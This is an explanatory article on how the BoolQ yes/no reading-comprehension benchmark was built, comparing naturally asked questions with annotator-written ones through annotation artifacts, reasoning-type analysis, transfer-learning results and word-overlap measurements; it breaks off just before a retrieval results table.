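# Having annotators answer natural questions instead of writing them in reading-comprehension benchmarks

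## What does it mean to answer questions rather than write them?

In artificial intelligence, reading comprehension is the task of reading a text and answering questions about it. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts, questions and correct answers used to score models. A benchmark often needs many thousands of questions, and there are two main ways to get them. Its builders can pay people to write questions, or they can collect questions that people have already asked, for instance of a search engine, and pay only for the answers. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) took the second approach in *BoolQ*, a dataset of 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google. They argued that asking annotators only to answer questions makes it possible to build datasets that "contain more inference and have higher quality labels".

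### What an example consists of

An example in a reading-comprehension benchmark has three parts: a passage, a question and an answer. In one BoolQ example, the passage states that the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, "have advanced to the Stanley Cup finals once" and lost to the Pittsburgh Penguins in 2016. The question, which someone had asked Google, is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" The answer is no, but the excerpt doesn't state this. A reader has to know that a team wins the Cup by winning the finals, and take "once" to mean that the finals the Sharks lost were the only ones they reached.

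*Inference* here means reasoning of this kind: anything a reader needs beyond recognising that the passage states or denies, in different wording, what the question asks. "Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame?" needs no inference, because its passage reports Brown's induction into the Pro Football Hall of Fame. BoolQ also contains a question about whether Michigan has any nuclear power plants, with a passage about the three that supply the state. That question counts as needing inference, even though the only step is from "three" to "any".

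An annotator asked to make up a yes/no question while looking at the Sharks passage might write "Did the Sharks lose to the Pittsburgh Penguins in 2016?" or "Have the Sharks ever reached the Stanley Cup finals?" Both questions are invented for illustration, and matching words is enough to answer either. In a talk presenting the dataset, Clark, Lee and colleagues made the same point about the same sentence, also with invented examples. They contrasted two shallow statements, that the Sharks advanced in 2016 and that they lost to the Penguins, with the inferred one that the Sharks have never won the Cup. A writer could still think of the harder question, and it would take an experiment to measure how often writers do.

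### Annotators, labels and natural language inference

An annotator is someone paid to write or label examples for a dataset, and a crowdworker is an annotator hired through an online marketplace. Crowdworkers helped create 37 of the 60 datasets that *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021) surveyed. Depending on the dataset's design, an annotator may write the question, search for a passage that answers it, mark the answer, or check what someone else marked.

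The *gold label* is the answer counted as correct in scoring, and dataset builders determine it in different ways. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used a majority vote of five people for its evaluation examples, including the person who wrote the example. In BoolQ, the gold label is a single annotator's answer.

MultiNLI, the corpus that Williams and colleagues built, contains pairs of sentences rather than questions. It is for a related task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The instructions for an older corpus, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), gave annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails that there are animals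 outdoors and contradicts the hypothesis that the pets are sitting on a couch. It neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis that some puppies are running to catch a stick, so the label for that hypothesis is "neutral".

Answering a yes/no question about a passage is similar to NLI. The question about the Sharks can be restated as the claim that they have won a Stanley Cup, which the passage contradicts. Much of the evidence about what happens when annotators write examples comes from NLI, and this similarity makes it relevant to reading comprehension, although an NLI premise is usually one sentence and a BoolQ passage is a paragraph.

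### Clues that let a model skip the reading

People who write examples to order develop habits, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call the resulting patterns *annotation artifacts* in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. In one of their SNLI examples, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are "at least" three people on the dock, the neutral one adds a purpose by stating that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction contains a "not". If annotators keep using the same device for the same label, a model can learn the association and guess the label without using the premise.

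Researchers look for artifacts with a *partial-input baseline*, a model that sees only part of each example. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, for instance the question without the passage.
2. Strip the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the stripped training data.
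4. Score it on the stripped test data.

A partial-input model is compared with the *majority baseline*, the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. In BoolQ, always answering "yes" scores about 62%. If a partial-input model does much better than the majority baseline, the part of the input it sees contains a clue to the answer.

A dataset can still be flawed when a model that sees only part of the input does no better than chance. Feng and colleagues showed this with a deliberately flawed version of SNLI. They copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it can do no better than chance, while a model with the full input can read the answer from the premise. A premise-only model would expose this flaw, so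 they built a second version in which code words stand for the labels, with each code split between the premise and the hypothesis so that neither half is useful alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also repeats a caution from earlier work that a successful partial-input baseline proves a clue exists, but a model trained on the full input may not rely on it.

*Lexical overlap*, the words that a question shares with the passage that answers it, is a clue of another sort, since it shows up only when a model has both texts. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, measured the equivalent for NLI by dividing the number of distinct words the two sentences share by the number of distinct words in both together:

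overlap = |P ∩ H| / |P ∪ H|

where P is the set of words in the premise and H the set in the hypothesis. "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors" share one word, "are", out of ten, so their overlap is 0.1. In the Sharks example, every word of the invented question about losing to the Penguins, apart from "did", appears in the passage if "lose" and "losing" count as one word. The natural question also shares "Sharks" and "Stanley Cup" with the passage, but the word that matters, "won", is missing from the excerpt.

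### From writing everything to writing nothing

In the fullest version of the writing design, annotators see the passage as they write. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) by showing crowdworkers a Wikipedia paragraph and asking for up to five questions in about four minutes. The workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph. The instructions told them to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. MultiNLI's annotators also wrote with the text in view, but they wrote sentences to fit given labels. For each sentence they were shown, they wrote one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

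Other benchmarks still have annotators write questions but hide the answer from them, so that its wording doesn't influence theirs. Questions obtained this way are *elicited questions*. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) paired crowdworkers as "student" and "teacher". The student saw the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article and the heading of one of its sections, and asked questions to learn what the section contained. Only the teacher could read the section, and replied by selecting a piece of it or marking that it held no answer. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020), a dataset in 11 languages, gave annotators only the first 100 characters of an article as a prompt. They were to ask something they wanted to know that the prompt did not answer, however loosely related. For example, a prompt about apples as a fruit might lead someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. A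 Google search then found a Wikipedia article for each question, and annotators looked in it for an answer.

In the next group of designs, nobody writes questions for the dataset. *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos et al., 2016) sampled queries from Bing search logs, retrieved about ten passages for each, and had human editors compose answers from the passages or mark the question as unanswerable. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki et al.) paired Google queries with Wikipedia pages. Before seeing the page, annotators judged whether the question was a clear request for facts. They then selected the part of the page that answered it and, where possible, a short answer within that part. BoolQ uses the same procedure with a filter for yes/no questions. *WildSEEK* (2026) collects 3,077 information-seeking queries that people put to language models rather than search engines.

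In the most extreme case, no one asks a question. Vania and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar sentences in news archives and Wikipedia. They also took matched sentences in two languages and had software translate one of them into English. Crowdworkers then labelled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

### Four choices inside one range

These designs can differ in four separate ways: whether the asker sees the text, whether the asker wants to know the answer, who decides what the answer is, and which questions the builders filter out. A single scale from artificial to natural would not capture these differences.

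| Dataset | Does the asker see the text? | Does the asker want to know? | Who decides the answer? | What do the builders filter out or discourage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Yes | No | The writer; other workers add answers for evaluation | Questions that no stretch of the paragraph answers |
| MultiNLI | Yes | No; the writer composes statements | The writer; four others also vote in evaluation data | Evaluation pairs on which no three of five people agree |
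| QuAC | Only a heading and an introduction | On instruction | The teacher | Dialogues with fewer than three questions and answers |
| TyDi QA | Only 100 characters | On instruction | Annotators, in a separate step | Requests for opinions, conversational questions |
| MS MARCO | No | Yes | Editors, from passages Bing retrieved | Queries that a classifier takes for non-questions |
| Natural Questions | No | Yes | Annotators, from a Wikipedia page | Queries under eight words, or with no Wikipedia page in the top five results |
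| BoolQ | No | Yes | One annotator, from a Wikipedia page | The same lack of a Wikipedia page, and whatever the annotator could not answer yes or no |
| Similar-sentence pairs (Vania and colleagues) | No one asks | No one asks | Crowdworkers | Pairs that score low on similarity features |

In practice, these choices don't always go together. People who write trivia questions know the answer but don't have a particular passage in front of them. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) makes this distinction between the trivia dataset TriviaQA and SQuAD. Writers for both knew the answer, which tends to put hints into the question, but only SQuAD's writers also saw the evidence, and the paper links SQuAD's unusually high lexical overlap to that. QuAC's students could not see the text, but they asked about a topic someone else had picked, and for that reason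 Clark, Lee and colleagues declined to call their questions natural.

Having annotators answer questions instead of writing them also leaves open who decides the answer. When a question comes from a search log, someone has to find the answer afterwards, usually with a search engine, so the choice of text leans towards what the engine returns.

How questions are filtered can matter as much as who writes them. For *SealQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that can search the web, researchers in language processing wrote questions and kept only those that every model they tried failed to answer in 10 to 15 attempts. Questions that pass this filter may be far harder than a typical search query. Natural Questions is also skewed towards harder questions, though less strongly, because its builders kept only longer queries, which they considered more complex.

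SQuAD and BoolQ differ on all four choices and in the form of the answer. If BoolQ's questions need more inference, we cannot tell from this comparison alone whether that is because the askers had not seen the passage, because they wanted to know the answer, or because the filter kept a particular kind of question.

### Information-seeking and probing questions

In their survey of the field, *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) treat the asker's purpose as the most fundamental of the four choices. People ask *information-seeking* questions because they want an answer they don't have, and *probing* questions to test whether a person or machine knows an answer they already have. Information-seeking questions tend to come from users of search engines and online forums, who usually have no particular passage in mind. Exam writers and crowdworkers write most probing questions,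 generally to test understanding of a given text.

The survey also finds that search queries are often vague or rest on unstated assumptions, and that they tend to involve less complex reasoning than the questions in some probing datasets, because users do not expect a search engine to handle complex questions and so do not ask them. This is in some tension with the claim in BoolQ, but the finding is about search queries in general, and yes/no questions are a small and possibly unusual part of them.

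Rogers and colleagues add that the distinction between information-seeking and probing questions is often unclear. A student choosing where to apply might ask "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?", but the question comes from SQuAD, and the crowdworker who wrote it could see the answer. An information-seeking question also becomes much more like a probing one when builders pair it with one document that probably answers it. BoolQ goes further and gives the model the paragraph in which an annotator found the answer. The person who asked about the Sharks wanted to know whether they had ever won the Cup, but BoolQ uses the question to test a model on a paragraph that the person did not choose.

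## How was BoolQ built, and how much inference do its questions need?

Clark and colleagues added a filter to the Natural Questions collection procedure to find yes/no questions among anonymised Google queries. A query passes if it is long enough and its first word is "did", "do", "does", "is", "are", "was", "were", "have", "has", "can", "could", "will" or "would". "Should" is not on the list, so the filter excludes many requests for advice.

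If the top five search results include a Wikipedia page, an annotator receives it with the question and works through three steps:

1. Before seeing the page, the annotator checks that the question is a clear request for facts. In their talk on the dataset, Clark and colleagues gave "Is chess a fun game?" as an example of a question that fails and "Has a car ever gone the speed of sound?" as one that passes.
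2. The annotator looks through the article for a passage with enough information to answer the question, or marks the question as not answerable.
3. The annotator marks the answer as "yes" or "no".

The second step makes the procedure labor-intensive, because annotators may have to search a whole article and read it closely. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that the pool of about 50 annotators for Natural Questions took an average of 80 seconds per question.

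### What the procedure discards

BoolQ leaves out every question that an annotator rejected, could not answer from the article, or could not answer with yes or no. Clark and colleagues do not report how many questions each step removed. As a rough guide, annotators for Natural Questions rejected 14% of questions as bad and found no usable answer on the page for another 37%. But only about 1% of its questions ended up with a yes/no answer, so the rates for BoolQ's queries could be quite different.

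Natural Questions keeps the unanswered questions, because its builders see deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task. BoolQ leaves them out, so a model can assume that the passage answers the question. In *Yes, No or IDK*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022) added unanswerable questions to BoolQ, with "I don't know" as a third answer, and found the new task considerably harder than the original.

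Clark and colleagues gave models the chosen passage, rather than the whole page as in Natural Questions, partly to avoid articles whose paragraphs conflict and partly to keep the text short enough for existing NLI models. A model therefore doesn't have to find the evidence or notice that it is missing, so any inference a question needs is in getting from the passage to the answer.

### Size and contents

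This procedure produced about 13,000 questions, and Clark and colleagues added about 3,000 yes/no questions from the training data of Natural Questions. Google Research's *BoolQ Dataset* (2019) describes a release of 15,942 examples: 9,427 for training, 3,270 for development (tuning and comparing models) and 3,245 for testing. All the questions from Natural Questions are in the training set, so nearly a third of the training data passed through a different query filter. That probably explains why the training set includes "Legal to break out of prison in Germany?", which starts with none of the thirteen words.

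The questions average about 9 words and the passages 108. One author sorted 200 questions by topic and by the kind of information they ask for. Entertainment and science each accounted for 22%, sports for 11% and law or government for 10%. About one question in seven asked whether something exists ("Is there any dollar bill higher than a 100?"), and as many asked whether something goes by a certain name or belongs to a certain category ("Is thread seal tape the same as Teflon tape?"). Another 11.5% asked whether an event happened, and the rest asked for other facts. "Yes" was the more common answer in every group, so guessing from the type of question alone does no better than always guessing "yes".

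### Six kinds of reasoning

Clark and colleagues also sorted questions by the reasoning needed to answer them from the passage. The examples below come from their paper and talk.

| Type | Share | Question | What the passage states | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing: the passage states or denies what the question asks | 38.7% | Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame? | Brown joined the Pro Football Hall of Fame in 2015 | Yes |
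| By example: the passage gives an example or counterexample | 11.8% | Has the UK been hit by a hurricane? | The Great Storm of 1987, a violent cyclone, caused casualties in England | Yes |
| Factual reasoning: the reader needs outside knowledge | 8.5% | Was *Designated Survivor* filmed in the White House? | Filming takes place in Toronto | No |
| Implicit: the wording would make no sense if the answer were different | 8.5% | Is static pressure the same as atmospheric pressure? | Aircraft designers try to bring the two as close together as possible | No |
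| Missing mention: the passage would have mentioned it if it were true | 6.6% | Did Mickey Rourke win an Oscar for *The Wrestler*? | Rourke received a Golden Globe, a BAFTA and an Academy Award nomination | No |
| Other inference | 25.9% | Is the sea snake the most venomous snake? | The inland taipan has the most toxic venom of all snakes | No |

By this count, 61% of the questions need inference. The authors sorted the questions themselves, but they do not give the sample size or say whether more than one person sorted each question or how often the sorters agreed. The six percentages match counts of 82, 25, 18, 18, 14 and 55 out of 212, and no smaller sample would produce all six, so they probably sorted at least that many. With 212 questions, the paraphrasing share could be off by six or seven points in either direction by chance, but most questions would still fall in the other categories.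 According to a footnote, the dataset changed after the analysis, so the figures may be slightly out of date.

The boundaries between the categories are a bigger source of doubt. The hurricane question counts as "by example", but its passage calls the storm an extratropical cyclone, so the reader also has to decide whether such a storm is a hurricane. A randomly chosen training example asks "Is The Talk the same as The View?", and its passage calls *The Talk* a "rival talk show". People might disagree about whether that phrase states that the shows are different or only implies it.

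The 61% also includes questions that need very different amounts of inference. Without the "by example" questions, some of which need almost no reasoning, the share falls to just under half. The largest remaining category is a catch-all, and its sample question only requires noticing that two snakes can't both be the most venomous. Other questions require more inference, such as Google Research's example "is france the same timezone as the uk", which comes with a passage about clock changes in 1944 and 1945. The reader must find that Britain went back to Greenwich Mean Time in October 1945, that France cancelled its own return the following month, and that France has stayed an hour ahead since.

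"Implicit" and "missing mention" questions make up only 15% of the total, but they matter for the argument about annotators because Clark and colleagues think a question writer would find them especially hard to invent. They are also the questions that the passage least clearly answers. Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021), in *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, had annotators re-answer 2,378 questions from BoolQ's development set, using about 500 words of the article as context, and highlight the evidence. The annotators marked 315 questions (13%) as unanswerable, although each has a "yes" or "no" in BoolQ. One was "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?", for which the supporting text never mentions Australia. Someone could read that omission as a "no", but Rosenthal and colleagues considered the question unanswerable.

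In about another 12% of documents, the annotators found only weak evidence. For the question of whether the Queen can dissolve Parliament, they had a passage stating that in 2015 Parliament dissolved automatically for the first time, "as opposed to being dissolved by Royal Proclamation". This implies that earlier dissolutions were by proclamation, but the passage doesn't mention the Queen's part in them, so the evidence counted as a weak "yes". The evidence was similarly weak for a question about whether the actors in *Grey's Anatomy* really sing, where the passage describes a vocal coach and four days of recording vocals.

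These figures don't give the share of wrong labels. Rosenthal and colleagues took the articles from a saved copy of Wikipedia, while BoolQ's annotators had used the live site, so the texts sometimes differed. Asking annotators to highlight evidence is also a problem for "missing mention" questions, because their answers depend on something the passage doesn't mention. Still, some questions that BoolQ counts as needing subtle inference are close to what other annotators would call unanswerable.

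Clark and colleagues sorted only BoolQ's questions into the six types, and did not sort any yes/no questions written by annotators for comparison. The 61% therefore shows that natural yes/no questions often need inference, but not that they need more of it than questions written by annotators.

### How models did in 2019

A classifier that used statistics such as the number of words shared by the question and the passage did no better than always answering "yes". BERT, a language model that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia, beat that baseline by less than five points when it was given only the question or only the passage.

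Clark and colleagues then tested models that read both texts. Their recurrent model, a standard design of the time, reads each text word by word and compares every word of the question with every word of the passage. They trained each model five times and took the version that did best on the development set to the final test:

| Model | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 62.2% | 62.3% |
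| Recurrent model | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Recurrent model, trained on MultiNLI first | 76.2% | 74.2% |
| BERT | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI first | 82.2% | 80.4% |

BoolQ's annotators agreed with the authors' answers on 90% of a sample of 110 questions. The best model of 2019 scored about ten points lower, and later models closed much of that gap.

Google Research describes BoolQ's examples as "significantly more challenging" than those in existing NLI datasets. The recurrent model scored 78% on MultiNLI, where guessing among three labels gives about 33%, and only 70% on BoolQ, where always answering "yes" gives 62%. These scores seem to support the description, but the model had 392,000 training examples for MultiNLI and 9,427 for BoolQ. Some of the difference must come from the amount of training data, and we can't tell how much from these scores.

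### Which other datasets helped

With so few training examples of its own, BoolQ was a natural case for transfer learning, in which a model trains on a larger dataset for a related task and then continues training on the target. Clark and colleagues tried this with the recurrent model and eight source datasets. The accuracies below are averages over five runs:

| First training set | Task | Examples | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on BoolQ (development set) |
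|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 69.6% |
| RACE | Answer multiple-choice exam questions about a text | 549,000 | 42.3% | 68.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Tell a right answer from a planted wrong one | 130,000 | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| Quora question pairs | Decide whether two questions mean the same | 364,000 | 89.6% | 71.3% |
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a SQuAD question | 108,000 | 79.7% | 71.4% |
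| MS MARCO, yes/no questions | Answer yes or no from web snippets | 39,000 | 87.3% | 71.4% |
| Natural Questions | Pick the paragraph that answers a question | 93,000 | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| SNLI | Natural language inference | 351,000 | 88.2% | 73.2% |
| MultiNLI | Natural language inference | 392,000 | 78.2% | 75.6% |

For the NLI datasets, the conversion was direct. The probability that the model gave to "entailment" became the probability of answering "yes".

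The result surprised Clark and colleagues because the datasets most similar to BoolQ helped little. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the MS MARCO subset consists of yes/no questions that real users asked, whereas MultiNLI has no questions. Size doesn't explain the ranking either, since the Quora dataset has nearly as many pairs as MultiNLI but added less than two points. The MS MARCO subset had other disadvantages, though: it is small, about 80% of its answers are "yes", and its web snippets read differently from Wikipedia.

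MultiNLI also helped BERT, raising its test-set score by 3.7 points. When BERT had only 1,000 BoolQ examples for training, MultiNLI raised its development-set score by nearly 10 points.

Clark and colleagues suspected that MultiNLI's main advantage over the other sources was its contradiction examples. Most of the other sources train a model to distinguish text that supports or answers something from text that is irrelevant. To answer "no" in BoolQ, a model usually has to recognize that one positive statement rules out another, as filming in Toronto rules out filming in the White House. They tested this by removing one class at a time from MultiNLI. Removing the contradictions eliminated nearly all of the gain from MultiNLI. BERT scored 78.4% on the development set, compared with 82.2% with the full dataset and 78.1% without MultiNLI.

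The same test on the recurrent model gives less support to this explanation. Removing the contradictions lowered its accuracy from 75.6% to 72.9%, which erased a little under half of the gain, and removing the entailments lowered it about as much, to 73.0%. Removing the neutral examples lowered it only to 74.8%. For BERT, Clark and colleagues report only the result without contradictions, so we don't know whether removing the entailments would have lowered its accuracy as much.

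### Does this show that BoolQ tests inference?

Because training on MultiNLI, which teaches models to judge entailment, helped most on BoolQ, many readers concluded that BoolQ must require the same skill. *HEFT* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, still describes the result as "strong evidence" that BoolQ mainly tests inferential reasoning.

In the original experiments, no model did better than always answering "yes" until it had also trained on BoolQ, which weakens this reading. If MultiNLI had taught a model the skill that BoolQ needs, the model should have shown some of it before that training. The switch from statements to questions may have interfered, although Clark and colleagues' early attempts to turn BoolQ's questions into statements did not improve the transfer.

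MultiNLI's advantage also shrank in later work. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) chose BoolQ as one of eight tasks for the benchmark *SuperGLUE* and repeated the experiment with BERT. Accuracy rose 1.6 points, from 77.4% to 79.0%. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) compared eleven source datasets using RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. RoBERTa scored 86.6% on BoolQ without any of them. MultiNLI was still the best source, but it added only 1.4 points. Cosmos QA, a set of commonsense questions about blog posts, added 1.1, and a dataset for telling positive film reviews from negative ones added 0.9. On 3,270 questions, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points, so this ranking isn't secure. The gain from film reviews also suggests that a dataset can improve scores on BoolQ without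 testing the same skill.

SciTail, an NLI dataset built from science questions, added 0.1 points in the same study. It has entailed and neutral pairs but no contradictions, which fits the idea that contradictions are what helps. However, SciTail is also much smaller than MultiNLI, which could explain the small gain.

*What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) used a smaller version of RoBERTa and at most 1,000 BoolQ training examples to compare 42 source datasets. Without training on a source dataset first, the model scored 62.2%, the same as always answering "yes". Training first on MultiNLI raised this to 75.9%, and RACE, the exam dataset that had not helped in 2019, raised it to 76.7%. The earlier RACE result may have been due more to the model than to the data. The recurrent model used in 2019 answered only 42% of RACE's own questions correctly, so it had learned little from RACE that could transfer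 to BoolQ.

Even training first on film reviews raised the score to 68.1% in this study, so some of the benefit of a first training set has nothing to do with inference. The model may just be learning to classify text. MultiNLI and RACE, which both require a model to judge what follows from a text, gave more than twice that benefit. That is expected if BoolQ needs inference, but it doesn't show that entailment specifically is the skill being tested. The sorting by reasoning type is more direct evidence, despite its gaps, because it is based on the questions themselves.

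BoolQ was meant to show the advantages of questions that no annotator wrote, but the best training source for it in 2019 was MultiNLI, a dataset whose hypotheses annotators had written for the task. Clark and colleagues noted that MultiNLI was known to contain annotation artifacts, but concluded that it could still be a valuable starting point for models that work with natural data.

Their case for natural questions is about what makes a good test, so this doesn't contradict it. A clue that lets a model guess the label can ruin a test, but the same examples may still teach the model something useful. Having annotators write the examples also has an advantage for training, because dataset builders can decide which examples they get. About a third of MultiNLI consists of contradictions because its annotators had to write one for every text, whereas a dataset of search queries has whatever mix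 of answers the queries happen to have.

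## Why would natural questions need more inference than written ones?

Clark, Lee and colleagues suggest three reasons why BoolQ's questions need inference so often. People ask for simple facts with words like "who" and "when", which leaves yes/no questions for more complex matters. Negation is rare in text, so a reader usually has to infer a "no". And it is easier to notice that a passage implies an answer than to write a question whose answer is only implied. They did not test these hypotheses. TyDi QA adds a fourth reason, which is that people who haven't seen the answer are not primed to reuse its words.

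### Do people save yes/no questions for complex matters?

Questions such as "Was Obama born in 1962?" are rare in BoolQ. Clark, Lee and colleagues suspect that someone who wants to know this will nearly always type "When was Obama born?", which gets an answer even if their guess about the year is wrong. An annotator who has to write a yes/no question can't ask "when", but can turn any date in the passage into a yes/no question.

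This could explain why BoolQ's questions can need a lot of inference even though, as Rogers and colleagues found, search queries in general tend to involve less complex reasoning. Search logs provide some evidence for it. In *DuReader*, a Chinese dataset built from the search engine Baidu, He, Liu and colleagues (2017) sorted 1,000 questions from one day of searches. Yes/no questions made up 15.6% of them, and nearly half of those asked for an opinion, such as whether learning to play Go improves intelligence. Only about a quarter of the questions whose answer was a name, a date or another entity asked for an opinion.

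So people do seem to use yes/no questions differently, but BoolQ's annotators reject requests for opinions, which removes much of the difference. The other half of Baidu's yes/no questions asked for facts, such as whether 39.5 degrees is a high fever, and He et al. did not sort these by how much reasoning they need. In a sample of 200 BoolQ questions that one author sorted, 30% asked for a fact about a specific entity, such as whether the Arch in St. Louis is a national park, which one sentence could answer.

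Even if this explanation is right, it applies only to yes/no questions. It gives no reason to expect natural questions that begin with "who" or "when" to need more inference than written ones, and if anything it suggests they need less.

### How does a reader get to "no"?

Wikipedia articles mostly state what is true, and people mostly ask whether something is true. To answer "no", a reader then has to infer that one positive statement rules out another. This can explain only part of the inference in BoolQ. About 38% of the answers are "no", but 61% of the questions need inference, so even if every "no" needed it, about 23% of the questions would still need it to reach a "yes". The query filter also excludes some negative questions, such as those starting with "isn't" or "doesn't", because all thirteen opening words it accepts are positive.

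The passage contains the same amount of negation whoever writes the question, so this explanation favours natural questions only if annotators use negation where search users don't. They do in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of 185,000 claims that crowdworkers wrote, often by negating a reference text or changing a word in it. *FaVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 30 of FEVER's false claims. Nine contained an explicit negation, such as the claim that the film *Southpaw* "hasn't been released yet", and four swapped in an opposite, such as the claim that the Athletics lost a World Series they had won.

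Park and colleagues created false claims from ambiguous Google questions. A question about when a film was made could have two correct answers, the year of filming and the year of release, and swapping them produces a false claim that someone might believe. Of 30 such claims, 18 involved things that are closely related but distinct. One claim was that Johannes Bell signed the Treaty of Versailles as Germany's foreign minister, when he was the minister for the colonies.

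Software assembled these claims, so nobody had the chance to write "not". The comparison shows what annotators do when asked for false statements, which is a different task from asking questions. An annotator who needs a question with the answer "no" can change a detail, as in "Did the Sharks lose to the Penguins in 2015?", and so has little reason to use negation.

### Noticing an inference and inventing one

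The third reason bears directly on annotators. In one of BoolQ's "missing mention" examples, the passage describes the daughter of Bonnie Blair, an Olympic speed skater, competing at the 2018 US Olympic trials. The question is whether the daughter made the Olympic team. An annotator given this question can infer that she didn't, because the passage would have mentioned it. To write such a question from the passage, an annotator would have to think of something that the passage leaves out but would have included if it were true.

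Writing such questions does sound harder, though Clark, Lee and colleagues concede that it is possible. They don't report how often writers do it, and the two types they name, "implicit" and "missing mention", make up a small part of BoolQ.

Planning an inference is difficult for someone writing a question from a passage. Paid writers might avoid this difficulty if they never see the passage. The question and the text would then come from people who knew nothing of each other, so the question could need inference without anyone planning it or being especially creative. Several datasets allow a check on this.

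### Asking without seeing the answer

TyDi QA's annotators saw only a 100-character prompt before writing a question. Clark, Choi and colleagues compare the prompt to things that make a person curious, such as a scene in a film or a dog on the street. In a sample of 100 prompts and questions, every question shared one or two words with its prompt, usually the name of something, and no prompt answered its question. The finished dataset does not include the prompts.

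Clark, Choi and colleagues expect questions to be less specific when the asker hasn't seen the answer. Someone who asks what sugar is made from, for example, might want a chemical formula or the names of plants. They also expect the question and the answer to differ more in vocabulary and grammar. In a Russian example, the question is how far Uranus is from Earth, and the article gives the distance between them. Each planet's name is in a different grammatical case in the article than in the question, so a search for the exact words would miss both names.

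To measure the second effect, they counted the words each question shares with the 200 characters around its answer, leaving out the 100 most common words. They compared TyDi QA with two multilingual datasets whose question writers saw the text. XQuAD consists of SQuAD questions and passages with translations into ten languages, and MLQA has SQuAD-like English questions that its builders translated and matched to articles in six other languages.

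| Dataset | Did the writers see the text? | English | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | No | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| MLQA | Yes | 0.91 | 0.61 | – |
| XQuAD | Yes | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.13 |

The English column is the most useful, because translation can't have affected it. The figures are raw counts, so longer questions have more chances to share a word. TyDi QA's English questions average about seven words. If overlap grew in proportion to length, XQuAD's would have to average 28 words for length alone to explain the gap, and they are much shorter than that.

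Low overlap makes a question harder for a model that matches words, but it doesn't mean the question needs inference. "Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame?" would need no inference even if its passage stated the same fact in entirely different words. The table shows only that askers who can't see the text don't borrow its wording.

Clark, Choi and colleagues also trained a multilingual version of BERT on SQuAD's 100,000 English questions and tested it on a simplified TyDi QA, in which each question comes with a paragraph that answers it. They measured F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

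| Test questions | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on TyDi QA | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.4 | 76.8 | 84.2 |
| Eight other languages (average) | 56.4 | 79.0 | 90.9 |

TyDi QA concludes that SQuAD's style of question has "very limited value" for training a model to answer TyDi QA's questions. That seems too strong for English, where the model trained on SQuAD came within 3.4 points of the one trained on TyDi QA. SQuAD did have far more English examples, since TyDi QA has only about 9,200 English training questions and many of those have no answer, but the model trained on TyDi QA also learned from the other languages. The large gap in the other languages reflects both the style of the questions and the difficulty of moving from English to, say, Telugu.

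*AmbiFC* (2021) reports a much larger drop with BoolQ's own questions, which annotators rewrote as claims. A model trained on FEVER found evidence with an F1 of 75.4 on FEVER's claims and 19.8 on the claims from BoolQ. The BoolQ claims came with longer documents, though, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing either.

### When is matching words enough?

Three of BoolQ's authors, Lee, Chang and Toutanova, tested the same idea on retrieval, the task of finding a passage that answers a question. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, they compared a learned search method with BM25, a standard method that matches words. *MultiReQA* (2020) gives BM25's score for a document D and a question Q as a sum over the words q in the question:

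score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in the document D, and IDF(q) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. |D| is the document's length, avgdl is the average document length, and k₁ and b are adjustable constants. A question word that is missing from the document adds nothing to the score, so "handgun" in a question doesn't raise the score of a passage that only uses the word "revolver".

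The learned method turns the question and every passage into lists of 128 numbers and scores how well the lists match. To train it, Lee, Chang and Toutanova gave it single sentences and had it pick out the text that had surrounded each one. Nine times in ten they deleted the sentence from that text, so that matching exact words would not be enough. They then trained it further on questions and answers. Both methods searched 13 million pieces of Wikipedia and passed the results to the same type of reading model. The scores are percentages of answers that exactly match a reference answer on the test set:

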